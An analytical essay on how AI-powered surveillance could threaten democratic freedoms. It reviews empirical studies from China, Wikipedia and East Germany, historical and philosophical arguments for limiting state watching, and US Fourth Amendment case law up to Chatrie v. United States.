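This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most face recognition are often the ones that had the most trouble. The team's solution was to use the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police don't control. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the team combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. It then asked whether favourable conditions produced less unrest where police already had more face recognition. Without the control variables, the model is:

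unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

The team estimated that where local police had already bought an average amount of face recognition AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more face recognition than average, the same change in weather raised unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without face recognition did not suppress unrest.

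Face recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect either. This makes it less likely that well-run cities just bought more technology and also had less trouble. But police forces did not buy the software at random, and a force that buys it may also become stricter in other ways. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in the simplest version of the model it is significant only at the 10% level. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

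The study can't show whether the same software would reduce protest in a democracy, where a judge might release the organisers the next morning. It also can't distinguish people the police stopped from people who stayed at home for fear of being recognised.

Even in China, surveillance did not prevent the 2022 protests against covid restrictions. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, the government could not easily suppress them without serious consequences. On 7 December the government, which was also under economic strain, announced its biggest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters, and surveillance may have helped the police find them.

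### Choosing whom to prosecute

Nearly everyone breaks minor rules, such as those against speeding or jaywalking, and gets away with it because no officer is there. Tokson argues that pervasive surveillance could give police grounds to arrest almost anybody. Under current US law, an arrest lets police search the person, the car and, to a limited extent, the home.

Suppose each of a city's million drivers commits one traffic offence a week, and officers ticket 100,000 of those 52 million offences a year. A group of 500 activists would get about 50 tickets, the same rate per driver as everyone else. If cameras record every offence, the city has 26,000 offences by the activists on file each year and can pursue all of them while ignoring everyone else's. Because every ticket would be accurate, the activists could object only that the city had singled them out, and to prove it they would need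 data on the drivers it did not ticket.

Automation can also make enforcement fairer. A speed camera that fines every speeding driver leaves officials no choice about whom to punish. The danger comes from systems that record every offence but let officials decide which ones to pursue.

The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. Ball links to a 404 Media report that police used Flock's cameras to track a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis. Single cases are often hard to judge. The driver who raised his middle finger at the Border Patrol may have faced charges because of the insult or because he really did brake dangerously.

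There is better evidence that some officials want to target people and groups for their politics. The Innovator reports that a presidential memorandum of September 2025 told the US Justice Department to investigate civil society organisations and activists on the left. Brown (2026) writes in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that the FBI asked Congress this year for money to monitor and prosecute certain networks that campaign on migration, race and gender. The bureau said these networks showed "hostility towards those who hold traditional American views on family, religion, and morality". Brown is a political organiser who wants Congress to restrict surveillance. Neither document shows that the government has used AI to look for offences by these groups.

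### Deterring lawful activity

People who think they are being watched may give up lawful speech, reading or association, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles changed after June 2013, when newspapers began reporting on Snowden's leaks, including those about NSA surveillance of internet traffic. Penney picked 48 articles using keywords from a Department of Homeland Security document, and took their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 from Wikipedia's published figures. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and checked whether the line had dropped or changed direction.

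Views immediately fell by just under 25%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. English Wikipedia overall lost about 15% of its views in June 2013, which leaves roughly ten percentage points of the drop unexplained. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, because wars in Gaza caused huge jumps in its readership in two of the months. Including it makes the immediate drop over 30% but does not significantly change the long-term trend. The evidence is therefore stronger for a sudden effect than for a lasting one.

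Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to worry about reading. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views and the security articles about 19%. After a statistical correction for the way each month's views depend on the month before, the figures were 25% and 7%. The sensitive articles' loss was thus 7 to 18 percentage points larger, depending on the method. Fading interest in terrorism may explain some of that difference, because the Boston Marathon bombing had happened only seven weeks before the leaks.

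Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of Google searches, which Penney cites, found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell 5% after the same leaks. Declines on two different websites make a real effect more likely, though it is probably modest.

Unlike the Chinese study, this research mostly concerns people in democracies, and the activities they gave up were legal. Penney knew of no evidence that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia. The NSA's programs had already been running for years when people heard about them in June 2013. Surveillance deters people only when they fear it, and it can do so even if no official ever looks at the data. Page views can't show whether people also stayed away from demonstrations, which is a much bigger step than skipping an encyclopedia article.

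Experiments can test the cause more directly, because the researcher decides which participants face the threat of being watched, but not all of them find an effect. In one by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney discusses, the risk that embarrassing behaviour would become public online did not change how much participants valued their privacy, or make them behave more alike. However, those participants faced other people's opinions, not a government that could arrest or deport them. In a survey for Penney's study, 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid the terrorism-related topics if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that many would not avoid them.

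Some researchers expect people to get used to surveillance and any chilling effect to wear off. Penney's data can't show whether this happens because they end 14 months after the leaks.

The effect is probably larger for people with more to lose. The State Department intended its "Catch and Revoke" reviews of social media to cover "tens of thousands" of student visa holders, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025). A student who knows they could lose their visa over a post has a much more concrete reason to keep quiet than Wikipedia's readers had.

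### What informers did to trust

Surveillance can also change how people treat each other, and the change can outlast the government that caused it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) looked for such effects in the parts of East Germany where the Stasi had used the most informers.

A simple comparison might mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already discontented. The economists therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. The central government decided almost everything, but each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own way, so people on either side of a border had the same laws and similar lives but different numbers of informers around them. The economists used only the part of the difference in informer numbers that they could predict from how heavily the Stasi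 spied in the rest of each district.

They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average, had these effects after reunification:

- Trust in strangers was lower by 0.1 standard deviations.
- Monthly income was lower by 84 euros per person.
- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.
- People were less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

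The loss of trust came before the economic damage, and lower educational attainment explained much of that damage. In the journal version of the study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) again reported that denser spying had persistently lowered people's trust in each other and in institutions.

This is good evidence that spying caused lasting harm, but it comes from comparing heavier with lighter spying inside a dictatorship, so it doesn't show what surveillance would do in a democracy. The method of spying matters too. Stasi informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, and people learned that those close to them might betray them. Street cameras don't give people a reason to distrust their friends, but the AI-controlled accounts in Ball's scenario would be much more like informers, because everyone in a chat group would have to wonder whether its newest member was a person.

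### Needing fewer officials

A ruler who relies on thousands of police and soldiers needs them to be willing to obey. In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not shoot. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked him if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down.

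Tokson uses this case to argue that automated forces would remove an important check on power, because a machine feels no shame and follows its orders. He adds that human employees can document abuses and tell the public, as Snowden did. At the extreme, one person commanding an automated system could control an area without human supporters.

There is some evidence that AI reduces the number of people involved in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In the United States, government contractors advertise that they can scan millions of social media posts and have AI summarise the results, according to a Politico newsletter cited by the think tank Brookings. At ten seconds per post, about 140 people would need a year to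 read 100 million posts, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. A handful of staff could do the same work with software.

But the soldiers in Seoul were there to use force, and software that reads messages can't replace them. Tokson's argument about refusal mainly concerns armed or semi-autonomous robots, which American police have only begun to use, mostly for patrols and inspection. For now, a government that uses AI to find its opponents still has to send people to arrest them, and those people can refuse.

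His argument about whistleblowers applies more directly to surveillance, but automation can also help expose abuse. Flock's software recorded the searches for protesters and former girlfriends, along with the reasons officers gave, whereas an officer who follows someone in a car may leave no record. Automated surveillance therefore has fewer human witnesses but can have much better records. The records help only if they are kept honestly and somebody outside the government can obtain them.

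### If surveillance is so dangerous, why are democracies still free?

Cameras and bulk data collection have been spreading for decades, yet people in democracies still protest, criticise their governments and vote them out. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the Guardian, accepts that the threat to civil liberties has so far been "the dog that never barked". London filled up with cameras and life there hardly changed. After initial outrage, most of the world was indifferent to Snowden's disclosures. Someone who has heard warnings about surveillance since the 1990s could reasonably doubt the new ones.

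Ball replies that hardly anyone was watching. London's cameras record bicycle thieves, but the victims can't get anyone to look at the footage. The NSA collected far more than it could analyse. If Ball is right, we can learn from the past few decades what happens when governments record everyone, but little about what happens when they also examine the recordings.

The staffing figures from control rooms and the Chinese study both support this reply. In China, cameras had a large effect in suppressing unrest when combined with face recognition, but none on their own. The history of American surveillance also fits. In the 1960s the FBI had enough agents to watch only a limited number of people closely, and it chose Martin Luther King Jr. and the leading civil rights organisations. Brown writes that the surveillance was used to intimidate them and weaken their movement as well as to collect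 information. Democratic life was therefore disturbed for some people, and those the government chose to watch with its limited staff suffered most.

The Wikipedia study fits less well, because its readers seem to have changed their behaviour even though an official was very unlikely to be examining their page views. Some of the harm, then, doesn't depend on anyone watching, and it has already been happening in democracies.

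Legal and political protections may also explain why democracies have stayed free. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, writes that the United States and other democracies have immense surveillance capacity, but that better respect for civil liberties, due process, and oversight by courts and legislatures sets them apart from authoritarian states. If so, better analysis would be much less dangerous as long as these protections held.

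The two explanations are hard to separate using past experience, because democracies had both legal limits and too few people to watch everyone. AI is now removing the second constraint in some democracies, while the legal limits remain. London's police check millions of faces a year against watchlists, and American police have searched Flock's network for protesters, yet large protests continue in both countries. This is mild evidence that legal and political limits matter. But the systems are only a few years old, and no British or American government has yet used them in a determined attempt to suppress its opponents.

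Ball's reply is therefore a good reason not to be reassured by the past, but it doesn't show that democracies will lose their freedom once AI watches the recordings. A lot depends on whether governments keep obeying the limits. A government that stopped obeying them wouldn't have to spend years recruiting watchers, as the Stasi did, so its opponents would have less time to organise against it.

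## Why should no government, even a good one, have unlimited power to watch?

If democracies have stayed free partly because their governments obey legal limits, it matters why even a well-meaning government should accept them. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about this long before cameras existed. Their main arguments start from different premises, so an objection to one may not weaken the others.

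### General warrants

A general warrant authorises a search without naming a particular person, place or thing. In colonial Massachusetts, customs officers used a version called a writ of assistance, which let them search any house or shop for smuggled goods and order bystanders to help. In February 1761 a group of merchants challenged the writs in a Boston court. John Adams, the future president, recorded both sides in *Abstract of the Argument*.

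Jeremiah Gridley, who spoke for the customs officers, admitted that the writs took away "the common privileges of Englishmen" but defended them as necessary. He argued that everyone agreed officers could break into houses to catch thieves and even murderers, and that taxes mattered far more because they paid for the fleets and armies that kept the nation safe.

The merchants' lawyer was James Otis, in *Against Writs of Assistance*. He accepted that a court could let an officer search a named house if the officer swore to a suspicion about it. His case against the general writ comes down to this:

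1. The writ lets its holder search anyone's house on bare suspicion.
2. The holder never has to report back to a court, so nobody checks how he uses it.
3. Some holders will use an unchecked power out of malice or revenge.
4. Every householder's safety, including that of the innocent, therefore depends on the holder's goodwill.

Otis supported the third premise with an example. A judge named Walley had summoned a customs officer named Ware for swearing or breaking the Sabbath. When the judge had finished, Ware replied, "I will show you a little of my power", and searched the judge's house from attic to cellar. He then searched the house of the constable who had brought him in.

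Otis lost, but four years later an English court ruled against a similar power. In November 1762 four royal messengers had entered the London house of John Entick, who wrote for a paper that attacked the government. They had a warrant from the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, to seize him and all his papers. They spent four hours breaking locks and reading his papers, and held him for six days. He sued them for trespass.

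In *Entick v. Carrington*, as reported in Howell's State Trials, Chief Justice Lord Camden reasoned that anyone who enters another person's property trespasses unless some law permits it. He found no statute or precedent that let a secretary of state seize a person's papers, so the messengers who did this on a secretary's warrant were trespassers. The government's lawyers objected that ministers had issued such warrants for decades and needed them to keep order. Camden answered that booksellers had put up with the warrants out of fear, and he rejected the argument from state necessity because "the common law does not understand that kind of reasoning".

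He also compared the warrant with an ordinary search for stolen goods, where the owner had to swear that a theft had happened, describe the goods, go along to point them out, and answer for it if they weren't there. Halifax's messengers could take everything, with no inventory and no independent witness, so nobody could have proved it if one of them had pocketed a banknote.

Halifax's warrant named Entick, though writers often cite the case as the one that ended general warrants. Endicott argues in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* that the real flaw was that the minister had no legal power to order the search. The London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* (2016) credits Entick's case and several related ones together with establishing that warrants must specify whom officers may arrest and what they may search. Camden may not have spoken his most famous lines. According to Lincoln's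 Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, two manuscript reports from nearer the time lack them, and the familiar version appeared only in 1781.

Camden's reasoning gives limited help against modern surveillance. He told the government that if it wanted the power to search for libels, it could ask Parliament, so his rule stops officials from acting without a law but does not stop a legislature from passing a bad one. Otis went further, arguing that even Parliament could not authorise a general writ, because "An act against the constitution is void". Camden also remarked that "the eye cannot by the laws of England be guilty of a trespass", so his reasoning does not clearly cover a street camera, which records people without breaking into their property.

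His objection to unchecked discretion also fits AI surveillance better than Camden's objection to trespass does. An officer who can search thousands of cameras for any description, and give "investigation" as the reason, has something close to a writ of assistance, with the main difference that the software keeps a log.

### Officials who are not angels

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that experience shows "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it", and that even virtue needs limits. His remedy was to use one power to check another. If the same people make the laws, carry them out and judge offenders, they can pass tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically, and nobody is in a position to stop them.

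James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that the public should not have to rely on the good character of those in power. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since people are not angels, a constitution has to make the government strong enough to control the people and then oblige it to control itself. Madison considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted to give the members of each branch the means and the personal motive to resist the other branches, and to divide power between the states and the federal government as a second protection.

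The danger exists even if today's officials are good, because others can replace them. Otis gave an example in which an officer signed his writ over to his successor, Ware, without any court considering whether Ware was fit to have it. A surveillance system passes from one government to the next in much the same way. Suppose each new government has a 5% chance of seriously abusing the system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the next ten will do so is then about 40%. The 5% is invented, but the risk adds up over time for any figure above zero.

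Limits on what the state collects and connects are harder for an abusive government to undo than rules about how officials may use a finished system. Such a government could repeal or ignore either, but it can change the rules for an existing system quickly. If it inherits no database, it has to build one, which takes time and gives courts, legislators and voters a chance to object.

Surveillance also puts unusual strain on Madison's design because it records judges, legislators and journalists too. An executive that can search their messages may learn what they plan to do and what would embarrass them. Shared databases also weaken the division between federal and local power. When police in New York refuse to run license plates for immigration agents, they provide the kind of resistance Madison hoped for, but their refusal has no effect if the agents can search the same cameras themselves.

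But Madison wanted a government that could control crime and disorder. His argument supports dividing the power to watch and making those who hold it accountable to others, though it gives no reason to do without cameras.

### The kindly master

Both of these arguments are about the risk of abuse. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) argues that an unchecked power does harm even if nobody ever abuses it. This view comes from ancient Rome, where the law contrasted a free person with a slave. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans used the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do as he likes, but the slave is still not free, because he needs the master's permission.

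According to Pettit, someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates you in that choice if they can interfere at will, whether or not they ever do. For example, a worker whose boss could fire her for speaking about politics, but lets her speak at election time, can say what she likes only because her boss allows it.

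Applying this to surveillance requires a further premise, because reading someone's messages doesn't in itself remove any of their options. The information must also let officials punish or threaten people they could not otherwise have singled out. The earlier example of a city that records every traffic offence and chooses whom to pursue shows how this might happen. If officials can punish or threaten drivers at will, then on Pettit's definition they dominate all of them, including those who never get a ticket.

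This account also helps explain why AI affects even people whose footage no officer has ever looked at. Pettit holds that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere doesn't really have the power to do so. Much the same seems true of a government with millions of hours of footage it can't search. Once the government can find anyone in the footage by typing a sentence, it has power over everyone who was filmed, although it has recorded nothing new.

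For Pettit, power makes people unfree when its holder can use it at will, which the holder can't do if others effectively check that power. A state can therefore be strong enough to catch murderers, and so to turn on its citizens, without making them unfree. People don't need absolute protection, only enough to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whom Pettit is answering, thinks people mainly object to being treated as somebody's inferior. That requires the people involved to register the difference in power, for example when one exercises it or the other shows fear. On Kolodny's view, a secret database that nobody has used would not make anyone an inferior. Montesquieu would probably have found it harmless too, since he defined political liberty as a "tranquility of mind" that comes from believing oneself safe. Both views still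 give people reason to worry about surveillance that they know about or that officials use, but when surveillance is secret and unused, the only remaining objection is that it might be abused.

### Laws that everyone breaks

Camden also pointed out, in passing, a problem with earlier rulings that it was a crime merely to copy out a seditious libel. Libels tended to be popular, so if that was the law, "the whole kingdom in a month or two becomes criminal", and it would be hard to find an innocent jury. The English could live with such a law only because officials enforced it against so few of them.

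The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued for imperfect enforcement in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), soon after Minnesota had legalised same-sex marriage and Colorado and Washington had legalised cannabis. Legislatures sometimes pass unjust laws, and people often discover that a law is unjust by breaking it, or by knowing others who do, and seeing that no harm follows. If the police had caught every offender from the start, few voters would have had that experience, and the laws might have stayed.

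In 1955, when sex between men was a crime in England, an official inquiry called the Wolfenden Committee heard evidence from two gay men, an eye surgeon and a museum director, who testified under false names. Perfect enforcement of the law would have put them in prison long before, and the committee might have listened less carefully to two convicts. It recommended legalisation in 1957, and Parliament followed ten years later. Punishment did not silence everyone, though. The committee also heard from Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had been to prison for the offence and gave evidence under his own name.

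Even people who challenge unjust laws in full view of the police may need privacy to plan. Black students who sat down at segregated lunch counters in the American South expected to be arrested, and that was part of their method, but a government that listened to their planning could have stopped some of the protests. Gaps in enforcement also protect burglars and violent husbands. The argument for these gaps therefore does not justify leaving murders unsolved, but it is a good reason to keep automated surveillance away from minor offences, especially those that consist of what people say or do in private with other willing adults.

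### Recording every public conversation

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei says he thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation people have in public, such as on a street corner. AI could then transcribe and interpret the recordings, and combine them into a picture of the "attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens".

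The analysis is affordable. If each of 340 million Americans spent half an hour a day talking in public, in pairs, they would produce about 1.9 trillion minutes of conversation a year. Transcribing it all would cost about $9 billion at Google's price of half a cent a minute. The microphones would cost extra, and street noise would spoil many of the recordings.

Camden would have had few objections to this, because nobody enters a house or takes any papers. Otis would have recognised it as a search of everybody with no named suspect. On Pettit's account, the harm would begin once officials could search the transcripts at will, even if they only ever looked for kidnappers.

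Like Tokson, Amodei worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people. He therefore calls domestic mass surveillance a bright red line and "entirely illegitimate", and supports new civil liberties legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Congress can repeal an ordinary law whenever the majority changes, so such a law may not restrain the unknown future governments that are the reason for concern. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, but it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the country last adopted one in 1992. An ordinary law is the more realistic hope for the next few years.

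The essay is less clear about where to draw the red line. Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. This rule is hard to apply because London and Xinjiang both use face recognition, and the important differences are who is on the list and who can object. His red line also covers only domestic surveillance. He wants democracies to have powerful AI for intelligence work, and agencies that monitor foreigners' messages inevitably collect messages from citizens who write to them. Amodei has a stake in the matter, since his company sells AI to the US government, but his position has not been comfortable for the company, as its later dispute with the Pentagon showed.

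### "Nothing to hide"

After the Snowden leaks of 2013, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. The simple form of this argument is easy to dismiss, since innocent people also keep some things private. A stronger form accepts this but holds that officials looking for terrorists have no interest in those private matters, so most people lose very little and may gain some safety.

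The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007) that the "nothing to hide" argument treats privacy as the hiding of bad things, and so overlooks what happens to information after someone has collected it. Officials can combine harmless facts into a revealing profile, use data for a purpose its subjects never agreed to, or act on a mistake that the person concerned can't see or correct. Solove thought Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man can't find out what the authorities have against him, described these problems better than Orwell's Big Brother. AI makes the problem of errors more pressing, since mistakes accumulate as software links more records.

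The historian Quentin Skinner, who shares Pettit's view of freedom, gave a different answer in an interview with Richard Marshall. He said Hague had missed the point, because surveillance leaves people "at the mercy of arbitrary power" whether or not they have done anything wrong. Skinner said that only the absence of surveillance could guarantee freedom. He then conceded that security may require some, provided that people know in advance what the state monitors, why, and what penalties they could face, and that those monitoring them answer to Parliament and not only to ministers. The concession is sensible, but it means that his argument is really against unchecked surveillance.

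The case for limits is mostly about what a government could do to the few people who oppose it, so it holds even though Hague is right that most people would probably never suffer any consequences. A nurse with nothing to hide still benefits if a journalist's source can report a dangerous hospital without the minister finding out who it was. A majority might still vote to give up its privacy, but Madison warned in his essay that a majority united by a common interest puts the rights of the minority at risk, and people with something lawful to hide are usually a minority.

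### Machine sifting and emergencies

In December 2005, just after newspapers revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants, the federal judge Richard Posner defended the practice in *The Washington Post*. He argued that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't sentient. He added that sifting the messages with software first keeps intelligence officers from reading most of them.

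Posner's argument was more persuasive when the software looked for names and phone numbers. A language model can work out that two people are planning a strike, score how hostile they are to the government and put them on a list. If an official then cancels their visas, it hardly matters to them that no human read the rest of their messages. Posner assumes that the harm of surveillance is the embarrassment of having another person look, whereas Otis, Madison and Pettit were concerned with what the person holding the power could do next.

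Posner's argument still has some merit. A filter that looked only for, say, instructions for making nerve gas, deleted everything else at once and showed an officer a match only with a judge's approval would be much less intrusive than people steaming open letters. It would also be much less dangerous than an archive that officials could search freely. Posner proposed in 2006 that the government should be allowed to use what it intercepted only for national security, and not to prosecute ordinary crimes. So his argument is better read as one about which limits to set on what the software looks for, what it keeps and what officials may do with the results.

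Richard Posner's book *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) argues that constitutional rights should narrow when the danger to the public grows and widen again when it passes. Most people would agree that a city searching for a hidden bomb may do things it should not do at other times. It is harder to settle who should declare the emergency and who should end it. Camden recalled that Parliament had impeached judges in the previous century for ruling that the king could raise money without its consent in an emergency, and could decide for himself whether there was one. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which began after the attacks of September 2001, continued until 2015 despite its poor results. Emergencies can justify exceptional powers, but this record is a strong reason to give those powers an expiry date and to let someone outside the agency decide whether to renew them.

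### Weapons that anyone could make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a more serious challenge. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and humanity has not drawn one so far. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with an electric current, some metal and two sheets of glass. A few people among billions would have done it, and threats of punishment don't deter those willing to die.

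Suppose 10 million people could build such a weapon and one in a million of them tried each year. Police who stopped 99% of those ten annual attempts would still miss one every ten years, on average, so ordinary detective work would not be nearly enough. Bostrom describes a possible "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He acknowledges that a despot could misuse it and doesn't claim that the world needs it now.

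If his premises were true, they would defeat the case for an absolute ban on mass surveillance, because few people would accept the regular destruction of cities to keep their conversations private. The premises are also less far-fetched than they were in 2019. In the same essay in which he calls domestic mass surveillance illegitimate, Amodei warns that AI is likely to keep lowering the barrier to destruction on an ever larger scale, and he considers biological weapons the most serious case.

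But one can accept the danger without accepting the panopticon. Amodei's own main defence is to stop AI models from helping people make such weapons, which means controlling a few companies rather than watching billions of people. Governments can also restrict dangerous materials and equipment. Bostrom's argument applies only if measures like these fail, and nobody has shown that they must. Even then, a system for finding one kind of weapon would not need to record who attends a protest or let a minister search for critics.

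The panopticon would also create a new disaster risk. A government that could see every attempt to build a bomb could also see every attempt to organise against it, so if it turned tyrannical, its subjects might never be able to remove it. Comparing this danger with the one the panopticon is meant to prevent requires estimating both, and there is little evidence about either. Bostrom's case is therefore a reason to write an exception for extreme and specific threats into any limits, with independent proof that nothing narrower would work, but it doesn't justify building the whole system in advance.

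### Watching the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin accepts that cameras will be everywhere, and his only concern is who gets to look through them. *The Transparent Society* (1998) describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thinks people in the second city could stay free because the police would have to behave.

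Some of the evidence supports Brin. Outsiders with access to search records exposed both the Milwaukee officer accused of tracking his girlfriend and the police searches for protesters.

Opening all the cameras to everyone would do a lot of harm, though. The Milwaukee officer allegedly used a police account to follow his girlfriend, but in Brin's second city anyone could follow a partner without one. Schneier also objected in 2008 that equal information doesn't produce equal power. If you and a policeman demand each other's identification, he is still the only one who can make an arrest.

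Governments can avoid the first problem by publishing records of how officials use the cameras without releasing the footage. The second is harder to solve, because an opposition politician who can prove that the police tracked her car still needs a judge, a legislature or enough voters willing to act.

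## How far does the US Constitution already limit it?

The Fourth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". It also bans the general warrants that James Otis had argued against thirty years earlier. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe the place they will search and what they will seize.

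These protections mostly depend on whether officials have carried out a search. If a court decides that a way of gathering information is not a search, the amendment doesn't require the police to have a warrant, a suspect or even a reason. Much of the legal dispute over surveillance is therefore about what counts as a search.

### What counts as a search

Courts once treated government surveillance as a search mainly when it involved a physical intrusion. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had not conducted a search when they tapped a bootlegger's phone lines, because they had not entered his property.

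The Supreme Court changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth and recorded a gambler's calls. Justice John Harlan proposed the test that courts still use: the person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. Judges have never settled whether "reasonable" describes what people do expect or what they ought to be able to expect. If it describes what they do expect, a government could shrink the right just by announcing that it watches everyone.

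Over the next 16 years, the Court left much of the information modern surveillance relies on outside the test. It ruled in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 that a phone user had none in the numbers he dialled. These cases created the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. The NSA relied on the 1979 ruling for its bulk collection of phone records.

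In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help them follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court ruled that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, because anyone could have watched him. The defendant objected that this would let the police track any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that different principles might apply if such "dragnet" methods ever came into use.

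### Jones, Carpenter and the Baltimore planes

The Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the ruling that made the FBI get warrants for its GPS trackers. Agents had followed a suspected drug dealer's car for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, five of them because the agents had physically attached a device to the car. An overlapping group of five thought that such long tracking invaded the driver's privacy even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following a car for weeks had been so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, so people reasonably expected them not to. The tenfold cost test that Bankston and Soltani proposed two years later quantifies the same idea.

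In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of shop robberies got a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. One company handed over 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records are so revealing and nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras, or consider collection for national security.

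The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied *Carpenter* to aerial cameras. In 2020 a contractor flew planes over Baltimore for the police and photographed about 90% of the city every second in daylight. Each person appeared as a single pixel, too small to show a face, but analysts could follow that dot from a shooting to a front door, or backwards to where it had come from. In June 2021 the judges ruled 8 to 7 that looking through these pictures was a search. Police could work out who the dots were by combining the pictures with other records, including those from license plate readers, even though the planes took no pictures at night.

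The city had already ended the flights, and the ruling binds courts in only five states. But the ruling is the most helpful appeals decision for opponents of AI video search, because it concerns cameras over public streets and treats the ability to link records as part of the invasion of privacy.

### Chatrie v. United States

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security footage told the police little more than that he had come from behind a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. Google's Location History service was then recording the positions of more than 500 million users about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search had three steps:

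1. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of the 19, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them.

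The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can reveal a great deal, and that police could use the same method to see who had come to a political rally. She also rejected the idea that a search begins only when officials have learned enough, since the agents in *Katz* had conducted a search by recording just 18 minutes of calls. The police had picked their two hours out of a complete record of everyone's movements, and she called access to such a record "a virtual panopticon". On this reasoning, much as in Pettit's account of domination, the danger lies in what officials could look up, even if they choose to read very little of it.

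The government also argued that Chatrie had given his data away by turning the service on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them how often it would record them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to switch something on, so the government's rule would also have exposed their emails and photos.

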